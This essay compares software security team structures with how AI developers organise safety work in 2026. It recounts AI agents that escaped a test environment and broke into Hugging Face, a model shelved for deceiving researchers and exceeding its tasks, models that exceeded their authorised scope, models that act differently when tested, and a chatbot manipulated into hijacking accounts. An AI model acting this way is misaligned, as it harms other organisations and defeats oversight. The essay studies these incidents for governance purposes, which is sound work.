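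In late 2020 Facebook also broke up its Civic Integrity unit, about 300 people who worked on elections. Heath reports in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions* that they joined teams in Central Integrity, a larger organisation under Rosen. The unit did not work on software security, but its breakup shows how a headline can mislead, because Facebook enlarged a central group at the same time as it dispersed the specialist one.

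Facebook, by then called Meta, filled the gap in June 2022 by naming Rosen chief information security officer. Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022) calls him the first person in that role at the company, though Stamos had held a similar post under another title. In its annual report, Meta (2024) said that Rosen led the cybersecurity programme and oversaw the teams across the company that supported it. Those teams may still belong to several divisions, but Meta restored oversight of all of them by one person after nearly four years without it.

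When Rosen announced in June 2026 that he would leave, Meta kept the post and hired a successor, Assaf Keren, within weeks, according to The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026).

### A security team inside Chrome

Royal Hansen, Google's vice president of security engineering, writes in *Introducing our new book “Building Secure and Reliable Systems”* (2020) that he has seen organisations of many sizes struggle over whether security should be centralised or federated, independent or embedded. He gives this as a reason for wanting such a book. In the book, Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues (*Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*) write that the right choice depends heavily on an organisation's objectives and culture.

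Chrome was one of the first Google products with its own security team, according to Google's *Organization and Culture*. Tabriz recalls in *Case Study* that work on the browser began in 2006 without a formal security team. *Case Study* explains that Google's central security team could not simply do the job because little of its expertise would transfer. A browser is about as complex as an operating system, and Chrome ran on Windows, while most of Google's other products were quite different.

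Today the team plans secure architecture, finds bugs and helps to fix them, advises developers, and acts as a review group for all of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. These are nearly all of an SSG's duties. The team is embedded from Google's point of view, but an engineer who writes Chrome's image decoder sees it as a central group, because the reviewer, unlike a lone security champion, works for a different manager and has specialist colleagues to back her up.

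Other functions stay outside Chrome. Google's security engineers maintain libraries and lists of exceptions for the whole company, and Project Zero holds Chrome to the same deadlines as other vendors' products. The separation has not always been complete. According to Duo, Parisa Tabriz helped run Chrome's security team while also managing Project Zero. This probably helped the two teams learn from each other, but it also put a manager with an interest in Chrome's reputation in charge of researchers who publish flaws in rival browsers.

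Few products could support a team like Chrome's. The typical software security group is so small that splitting it among ten products would leave none of them with a team.

### Where each function went

| Function | Microsoft after 2014 | Microsoft since 2024 | Facebook after 2018 | Chrome within Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The SDL stayed company-wide, under the cloud division | The council determines the level of risk | No security chief until 2022 | Chrome's team has its own security principles |
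| Shared tools | Some stayed central | Security software teams report to the CISO | More automated detection; owner unclear | Google's engineers maintain common libraries |
| Penetration tests and red teams | Moved with the central group | Red teams report to the CISO | The red team stayed with Stamos until he left | Chrome's team looks for flaws |
| Release authority | Unclear | Unclear for a single release | Unclear | Chrome's team reviews; who can stop a release is unclear |
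| Incident response | The response centre moved with the group | Company-wide plans and product-level plans | Alert response restructured in 2020 | Chrome's team helps fix reported flaws |
| Offensive research | Unclear | Cyber intelligence reports to the CISO | Unclear | Project Zero, outside Chrome |

Attack testing was the work that most consistently stayed with the central group or the security chief. When Microsoft moved its central group, the penetration testers moved with it, and the company later put its red teams directly under the CISO. Facebook left its security chief the red team after taking away nearly everything else. A group that attacks the company's own systems is awkward to place under the manager of any one system.

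When companies announce a reorganisation, they list teams and executives but rarely say who can now block a launch, so it is hard to tell from outside whether release authority has changed. Microsoft kept the SDL in 2014, but that does not show whether a security advisor could still refuse a product at its Final Security Review as easily as before.

### How much the cases prove

Microsoft divided its group during the largest round of layoffs it had announced, and Facebook divided its group during an argument about Russia, so neither break-up was a clean test of how to organize security work. The new structure is sometimes better, but executives who need to cut jobs or reduce a colleague's role will describe it as better either way.

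The breaches are weak evidence that the break-up harmed security. The Exchange Online intrusion came nine years after Trustworthy Computing ended, and the decision to stop replacing keys came seven years after. Charney's team had kept its company-wide responsibility for secure development and operations, so on paper it lost no duty that would have led it to catch the old key. The break-up may have taken away some authority, but showing that would require internal records of security staff who objected and lost to the cloud division, and of similar objections that had succeeded before 2014.

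Facebook's 2018 breach came within a year of its reorganisation, but the reorganisation may not have caused it, because a flaw can sit in code for years before anyone exploits it. Having a central security chief does not prevent every breach either. In June 2026, when Meta had a CISO, attackers hijacked more than 20,000 Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support chatbot to change the accounts' recovery addresses.

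The rebuilding is somewhat better evidence, because companies do not usually pay for a layer of management they have found unnecessary. But a new security chief is also the easiest change to show a government board or investors. The Board had asked Microsoft to hold senior officers accountable, and the company may have created 13 such positions partly for that reason. This explanation fits Meta less well, because Meta appointed Rosen almost four years after its breach.

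The choice of cases is also a problem. Chrome is the best example here of embedding that worked, and Google chose it as a case study for its own book on security and reliability. A firm that moved its specialists into product teams and then had no serious incident would have drawn no investigation and little press. It also wouldn't appear in BSIMM if it had no software security group. There could be many such firms, especially among companies with one main product, where the head of the product and the head of the company have nearly the same job.

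Two very large companies reduced or scattered their central groups, and both later appointed people to oversee security across all their products. This suggests that a company with many products will find it hard to leave this oversight to product teams. The two cases do not show that scattering the specialists caused the breaches, or that the specialists have to sit together.

The 2021 decision on signing keys also suggests a practical check when a company says it has "embedded" its specialists, a word that AI developers may use about their safety staff too. At the time of the move, the old group will have had a list of unfinished repairs, temporary exceptions and paused procedures, each of which needs a named new owner and a date. If the company cannot produce the list, product teams have probably inherited risks that nobody told them about.

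## How AI developers divide safety work in 2026

At an AI developer, the group closest to a product team is the one that trains a model and prepares it for release. Much as in software security, somebody has to write the policy, build the tests, attack the model, decide on its release, respond to incidents and look for new kinds of failure. But a model can do harm before it has any customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test, so the rules for training and testing a model now matter about as much as the rules for releasing it.

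### Who holds each function

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from several departments recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI says the group can advise approving a release, running more tests or adding protections. Company leadership can accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

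OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets Californian and European law. Changes to it can be proposed by the heads of safety systems, preparedness, security, compliance and legal affairs, by the advisory group, and by executive leadership. The framework does not name managers who train models, unless they count as executive leadership. The legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the board committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

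Anthropic's main rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the version used in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether safeguards were adequate, and the board approved changes to the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, adds a review before employees start using a new model internally.

The table gives the date of the document or event behind each entry. "Unclear" means the public sources cited here do not establish who is responsible for the function.

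| Function | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Legal department runs changes; board committee oversees them (May 2026) | Board approves changes (2025) |
| Evaluation tools | Unclear; at least one public benchmark, with OpenAI's own scoring code (July 2026) | Unclear; an outside partner built some of the hacking tests (2026) |
| Adversarial testing | Internal tests, with outside experts where OpenAI chooses to use them (May 2026) | Frontier Red Team, outside partners and the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) |
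| Release decisions | Safety Advisory Group advises, leadership decides, board committee oversees (April 2025) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025); separate review before internal use (August 2026) |
| Incident response | Response teams under a company-wide plan (May 2026); safety and alignment teams review cases for disclosure (September 2026) | Alignment team assesses the model's behaviour (September and October 2026); who leads containment is unclear |
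| Research on new kinds of failure | Alignment team, perhaps among others (September 2026) | Alignment team and Frontier Red Team (2026) |

At both companies, people senior to the model teams and the safety staff make the release decision. OpenAI's arrangement is close to risk-owner sign-off in software companies, and it gives the safety group less power than Microsoft's security advisors had in the Final Security Review.

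Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, company councils, including the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council, reviewed plans for handling models that came close to a dangerous capability. Meta left more responsibility to its product teams when it automated its product risk reviews, though those reviews cover changes to features, not the release of new models.

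METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and the risks they pose, compared developers' published safety policies in 2025. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes shared features that include internal and external oversight, and conditions for halting development. As with the security checkpoints in BSIMM, outsiders can more easily confirm that a developer has such a rule than that the developer enforces it.

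### Safety teams that moved after 2024

In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future systems much more capable than people. It spread the remaining members across its research groups. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had just resigned and said publicly that safety had come second to products. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team that October. In September 2025 it moved the Model Behavior team, which shaped how models respond to users, into the group responsible for the later stages of training. It broke up another small team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026.

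Over the same period, OpenAI strengthened oversight at the top of the company. In September 2024, it made the Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee and said the committee could delay a release.

Google split its staff more explicitly. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the research division's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to put them closer to where the company builds its models. Other responsibility teams went to the central Trust and Safety group, where Google was investing more in testing.

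The work that moved towards the model builders was mostly research and shaping model behaviour, while central groups kept or took on testing at Google and oversight of releases at OpenAI. This looks like what happened in software security, but these are only a few reorganisations, and the best-known one, the closing of OpenAI's Superalignment team, is hard to interpret. The team did research and had no formal power over releases, so OpenAI mainly lost expertise and a group of people willing to object, rather than any written control. The closure also followed a dispute, as Facebook's 2018 reorganisation did, which makes the company's stated reasons less informative.

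### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off, when they got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline that shows how its staff responded:

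- In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.
- On 5 July, a day after heavy agent activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. The security team repaired the affected system, and the hacking tests resumed.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in. It had detected the intrusion itself.
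- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate, and the next day they connected the activity to Hugging Face.
- On 21 July, OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement.

The people leading the response on 5 July did not know that the agents had built a way to exchange messages, or why it mattered. OpenAI had a central security team, but what one group had seen in May did not reach that team in a form that would have led it to stop the tests. A software company's response team has a similar problem when an outsider reports a flaw to the wrong department. At OpenAI, the people with the evidence were colleagues, and they may have seen the agents' behaviour as a research curiosity rather than a security incident.

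OpenAI already had a written plan in its governance framework from May, which lists employee reports among the ways it detects AI safety incidents. Response teams are supposed to establish the cause, scope and impact of each incident. A plan like this depends on evaluators recognising incidents. Anyone judging a similar plan could ask how many reports of strange model behaviour the central team received in the last three months, and from which groups. If a company tests thousands of agents and its central team received no reports, they are probably going somewhere else.

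Monitoring also failed, because OpenAI was not running it on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In August, OpenAI required a new form of monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the tests. The monitor should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Someone outside the research team should set the rules for monitoring, because it adds about 20% to the computing needed and a team with a deadline would have a good reason to leave it off.

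OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The two reasons given in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* were the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was about to release, might reach the framework's highest level of hacking ability.

### What OpenAI gave to outsiders

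Several outside groups took part in the response on different terms. The table draws on the updates OpenAI (2026) added to its first announcement and on the later reports.

| Outsider | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Help with the forensic investigation and the post-mortem, and access to its cyber models for defence |
| The supplier of software that the models had exploited | Reports of the flaws they had found |
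| Other services where the models had used exposed logins | Direct notices to the owners |
| CrowdStrike, a security company | A role in checking OpenAI's account of what the models did on the affected networks |
| METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control | Six days on OpenAI's premises for three investigators |
| The public | A first account on 21 July and a technical report on 26 August |

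The public waited 36 days for the full report. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives pressed for details in the first week, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. That was defensible in the first week because early accounts of an intrusion can be wrong, as Microsoft's account of its stolen signing key was.

The outside investigation had a limited scope. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a Redwood researcher on contract to METR examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. OpenAI could redact information, but METR wrote that no redactions were important to its conclusions apart from cases noted in the report. METR later called for fuller investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder,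 these would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the company's planned remedies would work. They could take weeks or months.

OpenAI deserves credit for letting outsiders in at all. But the access was voluntary and on agreed terms, much as when a software company hires a firm for a penetration test, and the outsiders had no right to look at anything else. If a company wants people to rely on such an investigation, it should agree on the terms with an outside body before an incident occurs.

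In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and a procedure for handling future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, usually of complex cases involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who disagree with a decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership.

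This would have given the team that saw the warning signs in May an obvious place to report them. Its weak point is the track for larger investigations, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably go there. OpenAI may issue an early notice before it finishes investigating, but it does not have to, while the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to give one.

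### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal's account of the internal tests, summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond the tasks they had given it. It was supposed to be much better at working without human help, which is where those faults would do the most damage.

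According to Reuters, Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI therefore both set the standard and ran the tests. It is less clear whether OpenAI had written down a pass mark beforehand. In May the company described its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI that improves itself.

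OpenAI released its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, although its *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for hacking ability. At that level the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and OpenAI strengthened its protections and released the model. Reaching the published threshold therefore led to more safeguards, whereas a judgment about the newer model's behaviour stopped a release less than four weeks later.

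Under OpenAI's published rules, its leadership was responsible for the decision, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. The public accounts do not show whether the group recommended against release, whether anyone argued for it, or whether the board committee used its power to delay. These details matter because a safety group that can overrule executives has more authority than one that needs their agreement, even if the public announcement is the same.

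The decision is still good evidence that safety tests can stop OpenAI from launching a model. It came two months after the break-in, though, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful, and the loss was limited because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. That month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. A record of every recommendation that leadership rejected would show more about the safety group's authority than one shelved model does.

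On the day it confirmed the cancellation, OpenAI also proposed an earlier safety check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on the framework. Whoever accepts or rejects the documentation will be able to stop development itself, a power that software release reviewers never needed because ordinary software does not attack other companies while developers are still building it.

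### How outsiders check Anthropic

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of test runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed some transcripts, including one of a fourth incident, from January. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had a model review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious. Having to share the records led Anthropic to check that they were complete, before METR had written anything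 about them.

Another outside group, the UK's AI Security Institute, found a further case while testing Claude Mythos 5. The model went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. The institute published its account on 4 August, so Anthropic did not control when the public learned of it. In October, Anthropic's alignment team released its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), alongside an independent report. The team that studies a company's models will understand them best, but it is also judging its own employer's work, so a second report is useful.

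METR's most regular role at Anthropic is to review the company's arguments that its models pose little risk. The practice began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Anthropic published with one review by its own staff and another by METR. In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted version of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR also assessed AI agents that developers use internally, in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

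Three later reviews cover Anthropic's regular Risk Reports.

| Part of the Risk Report | What METR could see | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February 2026 report | The report and some non-public material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| Misalignment, August 2026 report | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | The risk was probably low, but the report's case was weak |
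| Automated research, August 2026 report | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | The risk was low, but a warning threshold may already have been crossed |

The first is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concerns the danger that AI could speed up research so much that people lose control of the results.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the misalignment review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples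 that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If risk is low only because models have limited ability, it will not stay low as they improve. The finding about monitoring also shows why access matters, because someone who read only the public report would have rated Anthropic's monitoring more highly than METR did.

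Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published in November under better terms. Anthropic could still remove non-public information, but METR could tell readers whether it had done so and whether any finding depended on the removed information. METR thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

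Anthropic decides how to respond to that disagreement. METR can publish its view but cannot delay a model or make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic had also updated this threshold since its previous Risk Report. It may have had good technical reasons, since tests go out of date quickly, but when a company sets a limit, changes it and then judges whether it has reached it, someone outside the company needs to track the changes. An outside reviewer should therefore get both the old and new thresholds and say whether the models would have crossed either.

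### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause alone

Anthropic's policy once required the company to stop training or deploying a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Its main argument was that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses some of its ability to do safety research on leading models.

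In November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

Anthropic may well be right that one company's pause would not make the world much safer. But the old commitment also helped safety researchers inside the company. Anthropic had set the condition before anyone had a launch date to defend, and a researcher who thought the company had met it could point to the text. Now the same researcher has to persuade the leadership to stop. In software terms, Anthropic replaced a checkpoint with a decision by the risk owner. The risk owner can still make the right decision, as OpenAI did when it paused training in August, but staff and outsiders have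 less to hold the company to.

### The EU's powers since August 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers of the outside bodies involved. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and restrict their access to the EU market. The Next Web reported that it can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act without a company's agreement, which METR needs to see anything beyond what the company publishes.

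These powers give AI developers another reason to keep records and incident reporting central, as the Cyber Resilience Act does for software makers. At OpenAI, the provider in the EU is OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees the most serious risks for EU purposes. OpenAI also has to decide every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It can leave a report as it is if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Releases were frequent enough in late 2026 that this exception could apply often.

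The extent of the Commission's powers over a company's internal research is not settled. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers internal tests like those that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own governance framework covers the models it has released. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

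## Predictions for what AI safety teams will keep

When security work stayed central in software companies, it usually needed at least one of four things: a scarce skill (penetration testing), independence from pressure to meet a launch date (granting exceptions), a view across many products (keeping the software inventory), or a single contact for outsiders (receiving reports of flaws). Work moved into product teams when a tool could do it, as with code scanning, or when it depended on knowing one product well, as with writing a fix.

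Scarce skill is the weakest of the four reasons for keeping a function central. A company can hire the skill from outside, and better tools can make it common, whereas product managers will continue to have an interest in the launch date. So functions that are central mainly because experts are rare should be the first to move into product teams as AI improves.

The four reasons help explain where a company puts a function, but not whether it has the function at all. Research on new attacks needs rare experts and a view across products, yet only a fifth of the firms in BSIMM15 had a research group. Customers, auditors and regulators ask for a policy and an incident response team but seldom for research, so a company can go without it and few outsiders will notice.

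This account also comes from the cases it explains, so its fit with them is little evidence that it is right. AI developers are a better test because most of their safety organisations are a few years old and still changing.

### Scoring the functions

The table gives each function at an AI developer 0, 1 or 2 points on each feature. The total adds the points for the four features that keep work in a central team and subtracts the points for the two that move it out.

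| Function | Scarce skill | Independence | View across models | Outside contact | Can be automated | Local knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Safety policy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Release criteria and exceptions record | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Adversarial testing | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Building evaluation tools | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
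| Research on new failures | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety training data | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Running routine evaluations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Staff education | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |

For example, incident response scores 2 for outside contact because users, researchers and regulators need to reach the company. It scores 1 for local knowledge because the engineers who trained a model usually have to help find the cause of its behaviour.

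The points are judgments, and weighting every feature equally is arbitrary. But the top and bottom of the table don't depend much on the weights. If independence counts double, the same three functions score highest and the same three score lowest. If AI makes the skills common, so that the first column no longer counts, adversarial testing and research each fall from 3 points to 1, the largest change for any function.

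### Published comparisons of security and AI safety

Several researchers have argued that AI safety resembles security. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) describes safety training as an arms race in which developers patch each new attack and leave similar ones open. It compares attacks on language models to memory corruption, because in both cases the system fails to separate instructions from data. It reports that for 22 months, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) takes more general lessons from security, such as using overlapping defences, watching for unusual behaviour and designing systems on the assumption that someone will eventually break in.

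Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that machine learning is too unlike security for such lessons to carry over. Engineers can swap neighbouring layers of a model with little loss of performance, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol may ruin it. His more important argument is that training usually has no adversary. Attackers adapt to a security method that blocks 99% of new attacks, so it soon blocks almost none, but a training method that produces good values 99% of the time keeps working because the training process doesn't adapt to defeat it.

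Pope accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. So his argument supports using the history of software security to predict what will happen to incident response and adversarial testing, but gives a reason to doubt such predictions about work done during training. These kinds of work were easier to separate in 2023 than they are now, because models have since acted as adversaries before release. The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was a research prototype, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it tried to deceive researchers.

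*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction between safety, which means preventing unintended harm, and security, which means defending against malicious actors. Safety staff at AI developers do some of both.

These works mostly compare techniques and include little about which team should use them. A technical difference matters for predicting who will do the work only if it changes one of the six features in the table.

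### Nine predictions for the end of 2029

The predictions below are for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each prediction except the one about research holds if at least three of the four companies fit it. The last column describes what would count against a prediction at any one company. The percentages are subjective estimates.

| Function | Prediction | Confidence | What would count against it |
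|---|---|---|---|
| Incident response | One central team coordinates it | 90% | Product teams deal with outside reports and regulators separately |
| Safety policy | People outside the model teams control it | 90% | A model team's manager can change a rule for that team's own model |
| Release criteria and exceptions | A central group keeps both, and executives decide on release | 80% | Safety staff get a veto that executives can't overrule, or only the model team records exceptions |
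| Adversarial testing | A central team leads it and outsiders do part of it | 80% | The model team leads the tests for a major release, or no outsider takes part |
| Evaluation tools | A central group owns the tests that count towards release | 75% | The model team chooses or edits those tests |
| Routine evaluations | Model teams run them | 75% | Central safety staff run most of them |
| Staff education | Guidance in tools and local contacts replace most central courses | 65% | A compulsory central course is still the main method |
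| Safety training data | Model teams produce most of it | 60% | A central safety group produces most of it |
| Research on new failures | All four companies keep a research group, and most smaller developers have none | 55% | One of the four closes its group without replacing it, or a survey finds groups at more than half of smaller developers |

Published policies and safety reports should be enough to check the predictions about policy, release and adversarial testing. Checking the predictions about routine evaluations, training data and education would require interviews inside the companies, because developers seldom publish who does this work. Researchers could also use a survey like BSIMM if it recorded who performs each activity as well as whether the company does it.

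### Incident response

Weir and colleagues identified a "starter pack" of 11 central security group activities that often occurred together in the same firm. Only one of them, incident response, came from the part of BSIMM that covers testing, operating and repairing finished software. The central group mostly coordinates the response. Black Duck notes that the engineering team itself is often the emergency team that changes the code during an attack.

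*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, calls AI flaw reporting "decades behind" its software equivalent. Developers often had two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, and many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels existed. So this is partly a prediction that companies will build something they now have only in pieces.

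One model is usually used in many products. Anthropic's Claude reaches users through its own website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. To fix a flaw, engineers need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, but most reporting forms either collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text. A central team can ask for the missing details once and then tell every affected product team.

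The biggest difference from software is that the same flaw can affect several developers' models even when they share no component that contains it. If a shared ZIP library has a flaw, each company can search its inventory for the library, but when a prompt gets past the safeguards of many different models, there is no shared component to search for. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports of such flaws to competitors, so whoever finds one has to contact each company. Their system, FLARE-AI, lets that person write one report and send it to several developers and coordinating bodies.

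If systems like this spread, some coordination will move from the companies to outside bodies, as it has for serious software flaws. Each company will still need someone to receive the report and decide how to respond, so this difference barely lowers the confidence level.

### Safety policy

Six of the 11 starter activities concern governance, including policy, and policy became central even in most security programmes that engineers had started.

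The best reason to doubt the prediction is that an AI developer has far fewer products than a typical software company. A firm with fifty products needs somebody to write one set of rules for all of them, but a developer with one main model could let the head of that model's team write the rules without duplicating work. The main reasons to keep policy outside that team would then be independence and regulators who hold the whole company responsible.

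Safety rules are also harder to automate than security rules. A central security group can turn a rule about card numbers into a build check and leave it running. Carlini (2024), a computer security researcher, says in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that he doesn't know how to write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. So people have to keep interpreting the policy, and if the model team decides the doubtful cases, it controls much of the policy even if another group wrote the text. Anyone judging a developer's safety policy should ask who decided the last few disputed cases.

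### Release criteria and exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic already leave release decisions to senior executives, and most software firms with a formal sign-off do much the same. AI developers also make few major releases, so executives have time to consider each one.

The main difference from software security is that developers can't fix a model's flaws one by one. A software company can refuse to release a product until it has fixed every known critical flaw. A model's safeguards may stop a harmful request in English but fail if the user translates it or encodes it in base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Fixing those two cases leaves an unknown number of others. A rule against releasing a model with any way around its safeguards would block every release, or executives would waive it every time.

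Release criteria for models therefore have to be measured by degree, such as how many hours a skilled attacker needs to get past the safeguards. If the criterion is 50 hours and testers need only 40 on average, someone has to decide whether the shortfall matters enough to delay the launch, and executives will want to make that decision themselves. The central group's best protection is to set the figure before testing starts and record every exception to it. If the group sets the figure after testing, 40 hours may come to seem reasonable.

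This prediction could prove wrong if a serious accident led a government or a company's board to give safety staff a binding veto. Williams-King and colleagues argue that systems whose failure would be catastrophic need formal methods, which give mathematical guarantees about how a system behaves. They cite a 400,000-line NASA program that had about four bugs (0.01 per thousand lines). At the usual industry rate of 15 to 50 per thousand lines, it would have had 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on the program.

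If developers could prove that a model was safe, safety engineers would have much more power, because an executive can't easily overrule a failed proof. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the model must never do, and Carlini says he can't write that statement.

### Adversarial testing

Independence is the main reason to keep this work outside the model team. AI developers will probably also buy in an even wider range of skills than software companies do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that red teaming a language model mostly means exploring what harm it could do, whereas in security it means testing an organisation's defenders. A good penetration tester may know nothing about biology or about how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal teenager, and few developers will employ a specialist in every such subject.

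The strongest difference between AI safety and software security puts outside testers at a disadvantage. A model may behave well because it has detected that it is being tested. Williams-King and colleagues compare this to malicious software that looks for signs of a virtual machine (a simulated computer that analysts use for tests) and does nothing harmful if it finds them. Testers of an invoicing service don't have this problem, but testers of a model need access to its internal reasoning and training history, and help from the people who trained it. The central team will therefore probably work more closely with the model's engineers than penetration testers usually do with developers.

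A clean test result is also weaker evidence of safety for a language model. Carlini says he can find out within two days whether a proposed defence for an image classifier works, but that nobody can do this for a language model. A company should therefore not use "our testers found nothing" as a release criterion.

Independent testing doesn't guarantee a proper repair either. *Security Mindset* (2022), written by a security tester with more than 20 years' experience, describes a client who was told about the same cross-site scripting flaw every year. The client kept adding filters for the latest attack instead of changing how its pages displayed users' text. An AI developer can make the same mistake by training a model to refuse the exact prompts in a test report. To prevent this, the central team needs to retest with new attacks and be able to reject a repair that is too narrow.

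### Evaluation tools and routine runs

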